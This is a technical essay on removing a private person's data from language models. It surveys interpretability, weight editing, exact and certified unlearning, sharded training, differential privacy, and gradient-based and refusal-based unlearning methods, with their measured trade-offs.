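Ten neurons can represent ten people if each person has their own neuron. If each person has a different pair of neurons instead, the same ten can represent 45 people. Each neuron then belongs to nine pairs, so switching it off damages the representations of all nine people. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internal workings of neural networks, calls the general version of this arrangement superposition, in which each concept, or feature, has its own combination of neurons. Superposition can work well if few features are present at once.

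Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong place to look and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used them on Google's Gemma 2 models and found features that activate when a model recognises a name, and others that activate when it does not. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about an athlete it recognised, or invent facts about one it did not. The features show whether the model recognises a name, but not whose name it is. An auditor might use them to test whether a model recognises "Mira Talvik", but the company could not erase her by changing them.

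In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, have one main job. The essay mentions a Trump neuron that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

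The essay also observes that smaller image models had a single neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If language models treat people similarly, they may have individual neurons only for famous people. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly half a million neurons, and web text mentions far more people than that. Talvik's name might activate a neuron for Estonian surnames, and suppressing that neuron would affect many other people.

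A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from one large model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the targeted neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though a neuron for Colorado occasionally served for tornadoes as well. The small rise in error is weak evidence about private individuals because it is an average over large amounts of text. A phone number from three web pages contributes almost nothing to that average, so the model could lose the number, or keep it in weak activations, without a visible change in the average.

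inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep for every token. The share fell as models grew, but the number rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Specific tasks can need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its behaviour on a test of matching verbs to their subjects. That was a grammar task, which is a poor guide to how many neurons a model needs for one person's biography.

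Shone and Dunlap (2026) report the most relevant of the late-2026 findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still trace how the model arrived at it.

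A fact can therefore be readable in a network without being stored in one place. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed it to erase one John would interfere with others. The same would apply to Talvik if the neurons behind her biography represented Tartu, bookkeeping and furniture. Each neuron would have a clear meaning, but only the combination would identify her.

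These results are compatible with entity cells, which appear early and may only give access to facts that many later neurons supply. They also fit the differences between models, since Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two models in which only 5 of 40 cells passed the injection test. There is a separate dispute about how much of any network researchers can now explain. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several critics of Cammarata's essay, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Because ordinary training does not confine facts about a person to a known set of weights, some researchers are changing the training procedure so that it does.

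### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. The key is the pattern of activations that a name produces in that layer. To change a fact, the method calculates a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix to a new one, W′, so that

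W′k* = v*

where k* is the key for the edited name. Among all the matrices that satisfy this equation, ROME picks the one that disturbs the values for other keys least. A developer could use it to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the place where the model stores the fact.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits succeed most often at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J outputs correctly, then edited it with ROME at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the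 possible improvement at every layer tested except the last.

One explanation is that each layer adds its output to the same stream, so an edit at almost any layer can add a vector strong enough to outweigh the original fact, wherever the model stores it. The original fact may still be in the weights after the edit. Such an edit may be good enough to correct a false statement about Talvik, but it is a poor basis for claiming erasure.

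Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including one in which the edit had to erase a fact instead of replacing it. The tracing results correlated most closely with editing success in a task designed to resemble causal tracing. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replied that the result depends on how researchers locate a fact. Some methods look for the components with the greatest direct influence on the output. These often only convert a fact into the form the question requires, so an edit there may fail when the question takes another form. The researchers instead edited the components that first bring the fact into the stream. These edits were more robust because they kept the fact out of the stream in any form. Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing and mainly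 measured whether an edit changed the answer, so the two findings are compatible. The newer finding suggests that location may matter little for changing an answer but much more for keeping a fact from coming back in another form.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether a successful edit proves where a model stores information. They searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model and found that edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. The injection experiment with entity cells is less open to this objection because the researchers adjusted only the strength of one neuron, and another entity's cell almost never produced the right answer. The objection applies more directly to a company that optimises a change to a chosen layer until Talvik's number disappears, then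 claims to have found and removed it. The company's success would be little evidence that the number had been in that layer.

Looking inside a model may be more useful for checking an erasure than for carrying one out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models already treated with unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

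## What theory can guarantee about removal

Inspecting a model can reveal that knowledge survived an attempt to erase it, but if an inspection finds nothing, a better one still might. Theorists therefore define removal by comparison with a second model that was never trained on the data. This definition gives the company a precise target, and some methods can be proven to reach it.

### Exact and certified unlearning

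Let D be the training data, F the forget set (here, the documents about Talvik), A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. It would make no sense to require that an unlearned model match a retrained one weight for weight. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require instead that both routes lead to any given model with the same probability. For every set T of possible models,

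P(U(A(D), F) ∈ T) = P(A(D∖F) ∈ T)

where D∖F is the training data without the forget set. This is exact unlearning. T could be, for example, all the models that output Talvik's phone number when a user asks for it. The company must make that result as unlikely as it would be if the model had never seen the number.

Certified removal, which Guo and colleagues proposed, allows a small difference:

P(U(A(D), F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D∖F) ∈ T) + δ

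The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε limits the ratio between them, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, this becomes the exact definition again. With ε = 0.1, the ratio can be at most about 1.105. For a phone number, δ can matter more. Suppose a retrained model would output Talvik's number with probability one in 100 million. If δ were one in 100,000, an unlearned model could be a thousand times more likely to output it and still meet the definition.

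Guo and colleagues' method, as Bourtoule and colleagues describe it, makes one calculated correction to the weights and adds noise to mask the small remaining error. It works for simple models such as linear regression. For more complex ones, it relies on a network trained beforehand on public data, and the proof of removal does not cover that network. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for models that sort inputs into categories, and that these methods do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

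Both definitions depend on how F is chosen. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) define the forget set for a named person as every training text that contains the name. They accept that this omits texts that refer to the person indirectly. A page that calls Talvik only "the firm's bookkeeper" would stay in D∖F, so the company could achieve exact unlearning with a model that had trained on information about Talvik.

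### Retraining and its cost

The simplest way to meet the exact definition is to delete F and run the training again. Documents that the new run never uses cannot affect its weights, so the company doesn't need to know how they affected the old weights.

Developers seldom publish what their largest training runs cost, but the number of chips they use gives some idea. Google used 2,048 of its AI chips to train VaultGemma, a small model with 1 billion weights, although VaultGemma's privacy method makes training more expensive than usual. Llama 3 405B, a Meta model from 2024, has about 400 times as many weights. Retraining also means discarding everything the company invested in the old model, including its later training as a chatbot.

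Time is also a problem. Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. The company could collect requests and leave out all the data the next time it trains a model from scratch. That would spread the cost over many people, but the old model would stay in use while Talvik waited. Some models learn continually from new data, so each version builds on the one before. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a request about one version then affects every later version. They also quote the French data protection authority, which accepts the high cost of retraining as a possible reason to refuse a request.

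Even exact unlearning can expose the person it is meant to protect. Someone who can query both the old and new models can compare their answers, and Graßhoff and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed removed data this way. The definition of exact unlearning doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the new model. If the company has already published the old weights, anyone who kept a copy can make the comparison.

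### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer first divides the training data at random into equal parts, or shards, with each document in only one of them, and trains a separate model on each shard without exchanging information between models. The developer also cuts every shard into slices. Each model trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. To answer a question, the system takes a majority vote or an average of all the models' predictions.

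When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the document, goes back to the copy of that shard's model saved before it was trained on the slice, and retrains from there without the document. The other models were never trained on the document, so they don't need to change. The result is exact unlearning, and with 20 shards a single deletion takes at most a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Slicing saves less, making retraining a shard at most 1.5 times as fast on average, because the last slices take the longest to train on.

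Those savings are for one document. If K documents fall at random into S shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Documents to remove | Shards to retrain, of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 (Talvik's number) | 2.9 |
| 10 (a person with ten mentions) | 8.0 |
| 50 (fifty people with one document each) | 18.5 |
| 150 (fifty people with three documents each) | 20.0 |

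Removing a person with ten mentions therefore takes about eight times as much work as removing a single record. Batching requests helps little, since removing fifty records at once takes more than 90% of the work of full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once the number of requests exceeds about three times the number of shards, or 60 in this case. For comparison, Google receives delisting requests for more than 60 web addresses an hour.

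More shards would reduce the work, but each model would then learn from less data. SISA was tested on image and shopping data, not on language models. With 20 shards and 50 slices, it handled 8 requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the right label was among the top five guesses for 19.45 percentage points fewer of the photographs. Starting from a model already trained on public data made the loss much smaller, but retraining a shard can't remove anything from that starting model, and for a language model, the public data would include the web text that contains Talvik's data.

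One remedy is to put everything about one person in the same shard. That could work for a hospital or a shop, which files its records by patient or customer. Web text is harder to divide. The newspaper story would tie Talvik's documents to Orav's, and the choir's contact list would tie them to every other singer's. If all of those people's documents had to go in the same shard too, it would keep growing.

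The proof also assumes that people decide whether to request deletion without looking at the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exact guarantee covers only such requests. But people are likely to write to the company because its chatbot has just produced something about them, so their requests depend on what the model learned. The study restores a deletion guarantee for these cases by assigning documents to each shard independently, so a document may be in several shards or in none.

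### Differential privacy and its unit

Differential privacy limits the influence of each piece of data from the start, before anyone asks for removal. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one unit of data, the training procedure must satisfy

P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ

for every set of models T. The formula resembles the one for certified removal, but it has no unlearning procedure in it, because the original model already meets the condition for every unit. To achieve this, the training program caps the contribution that each unit can make to a training step and adds random noise to the total.

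Some writers conclude that a model trained in this way needs no unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree because each unit keeps a small influence, while a person who asks for erasure is asking for none. Only ε = 0 would guarantee no influence, and the model could then learn nothing from its data. The objection is correct by definition, but a small enough influence could still make Talvik's number practically impossible to recover, depending on what counts as a unit.

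VaultGemma is the main test of the method on a whole language model. The VaultGemma Team (2025) trained it from scratch on the 13 trillion tokens Google had used for Gemma 2. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies per unit, which is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can hold several short documents or part of a long one. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

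For a person whose data is in k sequences, a guarantee of ε per sequence weakens to kε. Because ε is an exponent, the cap on probability rises quickly as k grows. Suppose again that a model without Talvik's data would have a one in 100 million chance of outputting her number. If the number were in one VaultGemma sequence, the guarantee would cap the probability at about 7.4 in 100 million. With three sequences, the cap would be about 400 in 100 million, or one in 250,000. With ten, the formula gives a value above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability. Talvik's three pages could fill 21 sequences if the sampling included each page seven times.

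These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. The VaultGemma Team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. But that test only detects long passages, so a model could pass it and still have learned a short number that several pages repeat. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

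Differentially private training clearly lowers model quality. The first three rows below come from the VaultGemma Team. The last is from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured how much of the models' writing on science topics was factually correct.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
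| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google compares VaultGemma's quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, as expected from a method that stops a model from learning rare facts.

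A guarantee for each person would suit erasure requests better than one for each sequence. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user where a developer can match data to users. However, that would protect the people who supply data, and other people wrote the pages about Talvik. To protect her, the developer would have to find all the text about her before training and treat it as one unit. Applying the same rule to everyone would also keep the model from learning much about any president or film star.

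### Models built for later removal

A developer can try to confine what a model learns to a part that is easy to remove, instead of limiting what it learns from each document. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole datasets. Each layer of the model has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. One expert trains on public web text. The owner of each further dataset then trains a new expert alongside it, while the public expert's weights stay frozen. Because training on a dataset changes only its own expert and that expert's entry in the router, deleting both removes the dataset's influence without retraining.

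Shi and colleagues tested models of up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the experts improved the average score by 41% over the public model alone, so the design need not reduce quality. But the seven removable datasets were large categories of text: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. To remove the newspaper story about Talvik, the company could delete the entire news expert or retrain it without the story. The staff directory and the choir's list would probably be in the public web text, which has no removable expert.

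Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, aimed for much finer control. They first showed why removal from an ordinary model is difficult. They trained small models on a collection of simple children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times, then tried to find and switch off the neurons that stored them. This damaged the models more than removing random strings did. The neurons that store ordinary sentences also appear to support general language ability. Talvik's phone number may be more like a random string, and the sentence about her employer more like an ordinary story, so the number could be easier to remove.

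Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits which weights particular data can change during training. Ghosal and colleagues tried a similar scheme in which repeated text could change only a reserved group of neurons, and all other text could change only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly and ended up worse than one trained normally. Switching off the reserved neurons made it even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

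Their own method, memorisation sinks, trains a shared group of neurons on all text and gives each sequence some extra neurons. Each sequence's identification number switches on the same extra neurons whenever the sequence comes up, and they stay off for most other text. General patterns occur in many sequences, so the shared neurons keep learning them. The exact wording of one sequence tends to fade from the shared neurons as other text changes them, but it builds up in the extra neurons, which other text rarely changes. After training, the developer can switch the extra neurons off.

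Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on web text with repeated children's stories mixed in. In an ordinary model, the prediction error was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on unseen ones. Switching off the extra neurons closed more than half of that gap and left general performance as good as in ordinary training. The shared neurons may still have held some of the stories, which would explain the rest of the gap. The method doesn't achieve exact unlearning because, unlike in FlexOlmo, the text to be removed also affects weights that stay in the model.

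Neither team tried to remove a person. To use memorisation sinks for Talvik, the company would have to give every text about her the same identification number before training, however the text was worded. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of the numbers, but those numbers marked repetitions of the same text, which are much easier to recognise than different texts about the same person. Like SISA, both designs have to be in place from the start, so they cannot help with a model the company has already trained.

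### Proving that data was not used

Suppose the company tells Talvik that it has retrained the model without her documents. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the new weights cannot prove this, because each training step uses an average over a batch of documents. Imagine a model with a single weight. Talvik's page would raise it by 3 and a football report by 5, so a batch of the two raises it by 4. A batch of two pages on tax law that would raise it by 2 and 6 also raises it by 4. Someone who sees only the resulting weight cannot tell which batch the company used.

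A training log doesn't prove that a company retrained its model without Talvik's documents either. The developer records the weights and the batch at every step, and an inspector repeats the steps to check them. A dishonest company could take the log of the original training, replace each batch that contained Talvik's documents with one that has nearly the same effect, and present the result as evidence of retraining. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They forged logs on standard image datasets by drawing many random batches and keeping the closest match. They conclude that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong definition of unlearning, since a company could meet it without changing its model. An outsider can audit only whether the company carried out a particular procedure.

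Later work suggests that forging is harder than this implies. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different results because of rounding, and a forger's errors must be small enough to pass for these differences. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding differences for several types of network, including transformers. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who repeated the steps would notice them.

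Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied how many possible data points could serve as forgeries. If a data point consists of d numbers and the inspector tolerates an error of ε, their upper bound on the share of suitable points shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is smaller than d and depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance divides the bound by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect. The result treats data as points in a continuous space, however, and text consists of separate tokens, so it is less certain how well it applies to language models.

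These replies weaken the claim that logs prove nothing, but they do not help Talvik directly. They assume an inspector who has the whole log, including the training data and saved weights, and enough computing power to repeat at least some of the steps. A regulator might obtain both, though the log would contain many other people's data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove it performed a computation without revealing the data involved. The design includes defences against two known forging methods.

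Exact unlearning is hard to verify because its definition compares probability distributions over models, and an inspector usually has only one model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model generally impossible to audit, and proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the data that was supposed to be removed.

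A single model can still provide evidence against the company. If the model gave Talvik's number a probability of one in four after the supposed retraining, chance would hardly explain this, and the company would probably have missed a copy of the number or not retrained at all. A low probability would be weaker evidence in the company's favour, because suppression could also produce it.

### What remains after perfect retraining

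Even a valid proof from an honest company would show only that it did not use certain documents, and the model might still output what they contained. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still produce images resembling Mickey Mouse because the training data included people's own photographs of the character. Mickey Mouse is more like a celebrity than a private person, since he appears in many people's photographs. But facts about Talvik can remain even if few other documents mention her, because a model can infer some of them from documents that have nothing to do with her.

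In the earlier comparison with a reference model, the company's model had a one in four chance of outputting Talvik's phone number and the same chance of outputting her home town, Viljandi. Perfect retraining would in effect turn it into the reference model. It would then almost never output the number, but the probability of Viljandi would fall only to one in eight, and the town might still be its most likely answer.

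This is complete success by the definition of exact unlearning. Whether it is enough for Talvik depends on her complaint. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if she objects to the company using her data without consent, correct guesses based on other people's data may not matter, provided the company was entitled to use those people's data. If she objects to strangers learning where she comes from, retraining has not solved her problem. To stop the model from guessing this through removal alone, the company would have to delete what it learned from other people who moved from Viljandi to Tartu, none of whom had asked to be forgotten.

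## How unlearning methods change the weights

Most unlearning methods change a finished model's weights through brief extra training or a calculated edit. None of the methods below has a proof of removal, so the evidence for each comes from experiments, nearly all of which involve celebrities or invented authors.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the ordinary training step:

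new w = old w + η × ∂L/∂w

If the company does this with the choir's contact list, each step makes the digits of Talvik's number less likely to follow her name. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls gradient methods the most direct and widely used approach to unlearning in language models.

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried unlearning on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. They targeted 200-token passages that earlier work had identified as fairly easy to extract, and counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen passages on average. The larger models reached that point with little or no loss on standard tests. Unlearning many passages at once did substantial damage, which the researchers reduced by unlearning the passages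 in groups, one group after another.

The damage occurs because the error has no upper limit. Let s be the score that the model gives the correct token before it converts scores into probabilities. The slope of the error is then

∂L/∂s = −(1 − p)

As ordinary training raises p towards 1, the slope shrinks, so a token the model has already learned causes little further change. Gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, and the slope grows to its full size. The largest weight changes therefore come from digits the model has already stopped producing, and the model also uses those weights for other text.

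Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta chatbot, and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they made the model unlearn two of these authors, it came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. After longer runs, models output gibberish. The best stopping point varied without a clear pattern. The company could not find it this way, because the measurement needs a retrained model for comparison.

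The usual remedy is a retain set. One version, gradient difference, combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, which penalises the model when its predictions on the retain set drift from those of the original. For Talvik's request, the retain set should probably include text about Orav and the other singers, since their data is closest to hers.

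### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed a loss that weakens the push as the model forgets. It adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected ones, which here are the true answers in the forget set. The training program minimises

(2/β) × E[log(1 + (p_new/p_old)^β)]

where p_old is the original model's probability for an answer, p_new is the current model's, E is the average over the forget set, and β is a setting above zero. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the quantity that gradient ascent minimises, log p, can fall forever. Differentiating the loss gives the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

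weight = 2 × p_new^β / (p_new^β + p_old^β)

At the start p_new equals p_old, so the weight is 1 and the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As p_new falls, the numerator shrinks towards zero while p_old^β keeps the denominator from doing so, and the weight fades. If the original model gave Talvik's number a probability of one in four, the weights are:

| Current probability of the number | Gradient ascent | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
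|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 40 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 400 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.00000008 | 0.31 |

The last row is the probability a retrained model would give in the earlier example. With β = 1, the push almost vanishes long before the model reaches that probability. A smaller β makes the push last longer but brings back the risk of collapse, because the method turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while their method moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

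On TOFU, they combined the method with training on a retain set and unlearned 20 of the 200 authors. Of the methods they tried, only this combination both preserved most of the model's other abilities and gave answers about the forgotten authors that a statistical test could not distinguish from a retrained model's.

Those answers were fluent and wrong. The model kept the form of a biography and filled in different details, as a retrained model would. If asked about Talvik, it might name another firm in Tartu as her employer. This would count as success by the definition of exact unlearning, but Talvik may not want the company to replace true statements about her with false ones.

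### Refusal training

The company could instead train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about Talvik. The training program takes questions from the forget set, replaces each true answer with a refusal, and minimises −log p for the refusal, as in ordinary training. This loss cannot fall below zero, so the model is less likely to collapse than under gradient ascent.

However, refusal training does not directly target the facts. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) applied it to Meta's Llama 3 8B for 100 famous people, one at a time. They scored how much of each correct answer the model still produced. The score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had learned how to respond to a question, but it still produced most of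 the facts when the format changed.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse questions about other topics. In the same test, the score on direct questions about related people and things fell from 85.3 to 45.6. Zhang and colleagues saw refusal-trained models answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, refusal training did lower the fill-in score, to 16.8, but it also lowered the fill-in score for related topics from 82.0 to 24.3.

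A refusal may also lead a user to conclude that Talvik asked for removal, if the model still guesses her colleagues' home towns.

### Editing a person out

Editing methods such as ROME can also replace a fact with "unknown", but they edit one association at a time, and a person has many. Han and colleagues found that separate edits for the same person often pull in different directions, so some wordings still produce the old answer. Their method, consistency-aware editing, calculates the edits together. For the actor Jackie Chan, it works as follows:

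1. The software collects facts about Chan from Wikidata, turns them into prompts and paraphrases them. About 70 prompts per person were enough.
2. For each prompt, it records the key that Chan's name produces in an MLP layer. It drops prompts whose keys add little to the others.
3. It searches for a vector δ that makes the model express ignorance when added to the residual stream. A penalty grows with the distance between each altered stream and the average of those before it, which makes the edits agree.
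4. It calculates one change to the layer's weight matrix that produces all these vectors as closely as possible, and repeats the calculation for other layers.

The change in step 4 is

Δ = R Kᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys for Chan, R holds the vectors δ, and K₀ holds keys for other facts. The software estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. This term keeps the change small for patterns that are common in ordinary text.

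On the same 100 people, the method lowered Llama 3 8B's overall score on the erased person from 79.6 to 15.9, and its score on related topics from 90.7 to 72.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first score fell from 67.9 to 19.8 and the second from 79.7 to 64.7. When the edited model was asked what nickname Chan got as a construction worker in Australia, its answer was that it could find no information. Models edited with two rival methods gave made-up nicknames, "The Gasman" and "The Smiling Assassin".

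The method worked less well when a prompt did not name the person, as expected, because it takes its keys from the name. A prompt about "the firm's bookkeeper" might still retrieve Talvik's data. The facts may also still be in the weights despite the low scores, because this edit, like one made with ROME, may only outweigh them.

### Making a known name look unknown

Other methods train directly on the model's internal activations. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the weights so that text about the target produces activations in a randomly chosen direction, which later layers cannot use to retrieve the facts. Yamashita and colleagues replaced the random direction, which has no particular meaning, with the activations that the model produces for names it has never seen.

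They used the sparse autoencoder features that Ferrando and colleagues had found for familiar and unfamiliar names, and changed the model's weights to make one person's name activate different features. They first measured how often each feature is active for known and unknown names. A feature active for 70% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.6, and any feature above 0.4 counts as a "known" feature. Those below −0.4 count as "unknown" features. The loss for one layer is

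sum over known features of max(z + c, 0) + sum over unknown features of max(c − z, 0)

where z is the input to a feature at the last token of the person's name, and c is a margin, set to 1. Once every known feature is at −1 or below and every unknown one is at 1 or above, the loss is zero and the weights stop changing. The program picks layers at random, because training on all of them at once was unstable.

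Yamashita and colleagues tested this on 100 famous people, stopping each run before accuracy on other topics had dropped by more than 10%. Accuracy on questions about the target person fell from 81.1% to 46.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 80.1% to 57.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Under the same stopping rule, no version of gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or RMU reduced it below 56.9% in Llama or 71.6% in Gemma.

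In a further test on 20 people, the researchers continued training until the model answered no questions correctly or the run reached its limit. They then converted the residual stream at the person's name into words, as Geva and colleagues had done for Joe Montana. After gradient ascent, the share of words related to the person was almost the same as before. This is strong evidence that gradient ascent had suppressed the answers but left much of the information in place. The researchers' own method reduced the share substantially, mainly in the middle and later layers.

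This would probably not help Talvik. The company's model may already treat her name as unfamiliar and still complete her phone number when the prompt contains the text of the staff directory. In that case, the loss would be close to zero from the start, and training would change almost nothing.

### When the request does not match the model

Most of these methods need a forget set, and Talvik can't supply a complete one. She can give her name and list some facts, but she doesn't know which of them the model has memorised. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a request doesn't match a model's knowledge.

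They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, and on all the facts about the other 180. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent with two kinds of request. The first listed five of the ten facts about each author. The second listed the same five and five more that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the right answer:

| Facts | Before | Incomplete request | Request with unknown facts added |
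|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, and known to the model | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known to the model, but not listed | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Unlearning the five listed facts about an author weakened the five unlisted ones about as much as it weakened facts about unrelated authors, so this damage was general. If Talvik's request lists her phone number and employer but not her home town, the home town may remain in the model.

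Adding unknown facts barely improved the removal of the listed ones, but did far more harm to everyone else. To a first approximation, one step on a forget set F changes the error on any other data D by

η × (g_F · g_D)

where g_F and g_D are the gradients for the two sets and the dot stands for their inner product, which is large when they point the same way. Kim and colleagues found that gradients for memorised facts overlapped little with those for the other authors, while gradients for unknown facts overlapped a great deal. With no stored fact to remove, the push falls on weights that many answers share. Unknown facts also have low probabilities, and gradient ascent pushes hardest on those. If Talvik listed everything she could think of to be safe, she could make the result worse.

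### Forget sets the model writes itself

Both problems would shrink if the forget set were built from the model's own answers. Kim and colleagues' software gives the model only a person's name and prompts it five times to list everything it can about them. GPT-4o splits the answers into single facts and picks out those that invite a follow-up question, such as the publication year of a book. The software prompts the model with these follow-ups and turns all the facts into questions. The model answers each question five times, and the software drops questions with inconsistent answers. Errors that the model repeats stay in the set, which suits erasure because a false statement that Talvik committed fraud would harm her more than a true one about her job.

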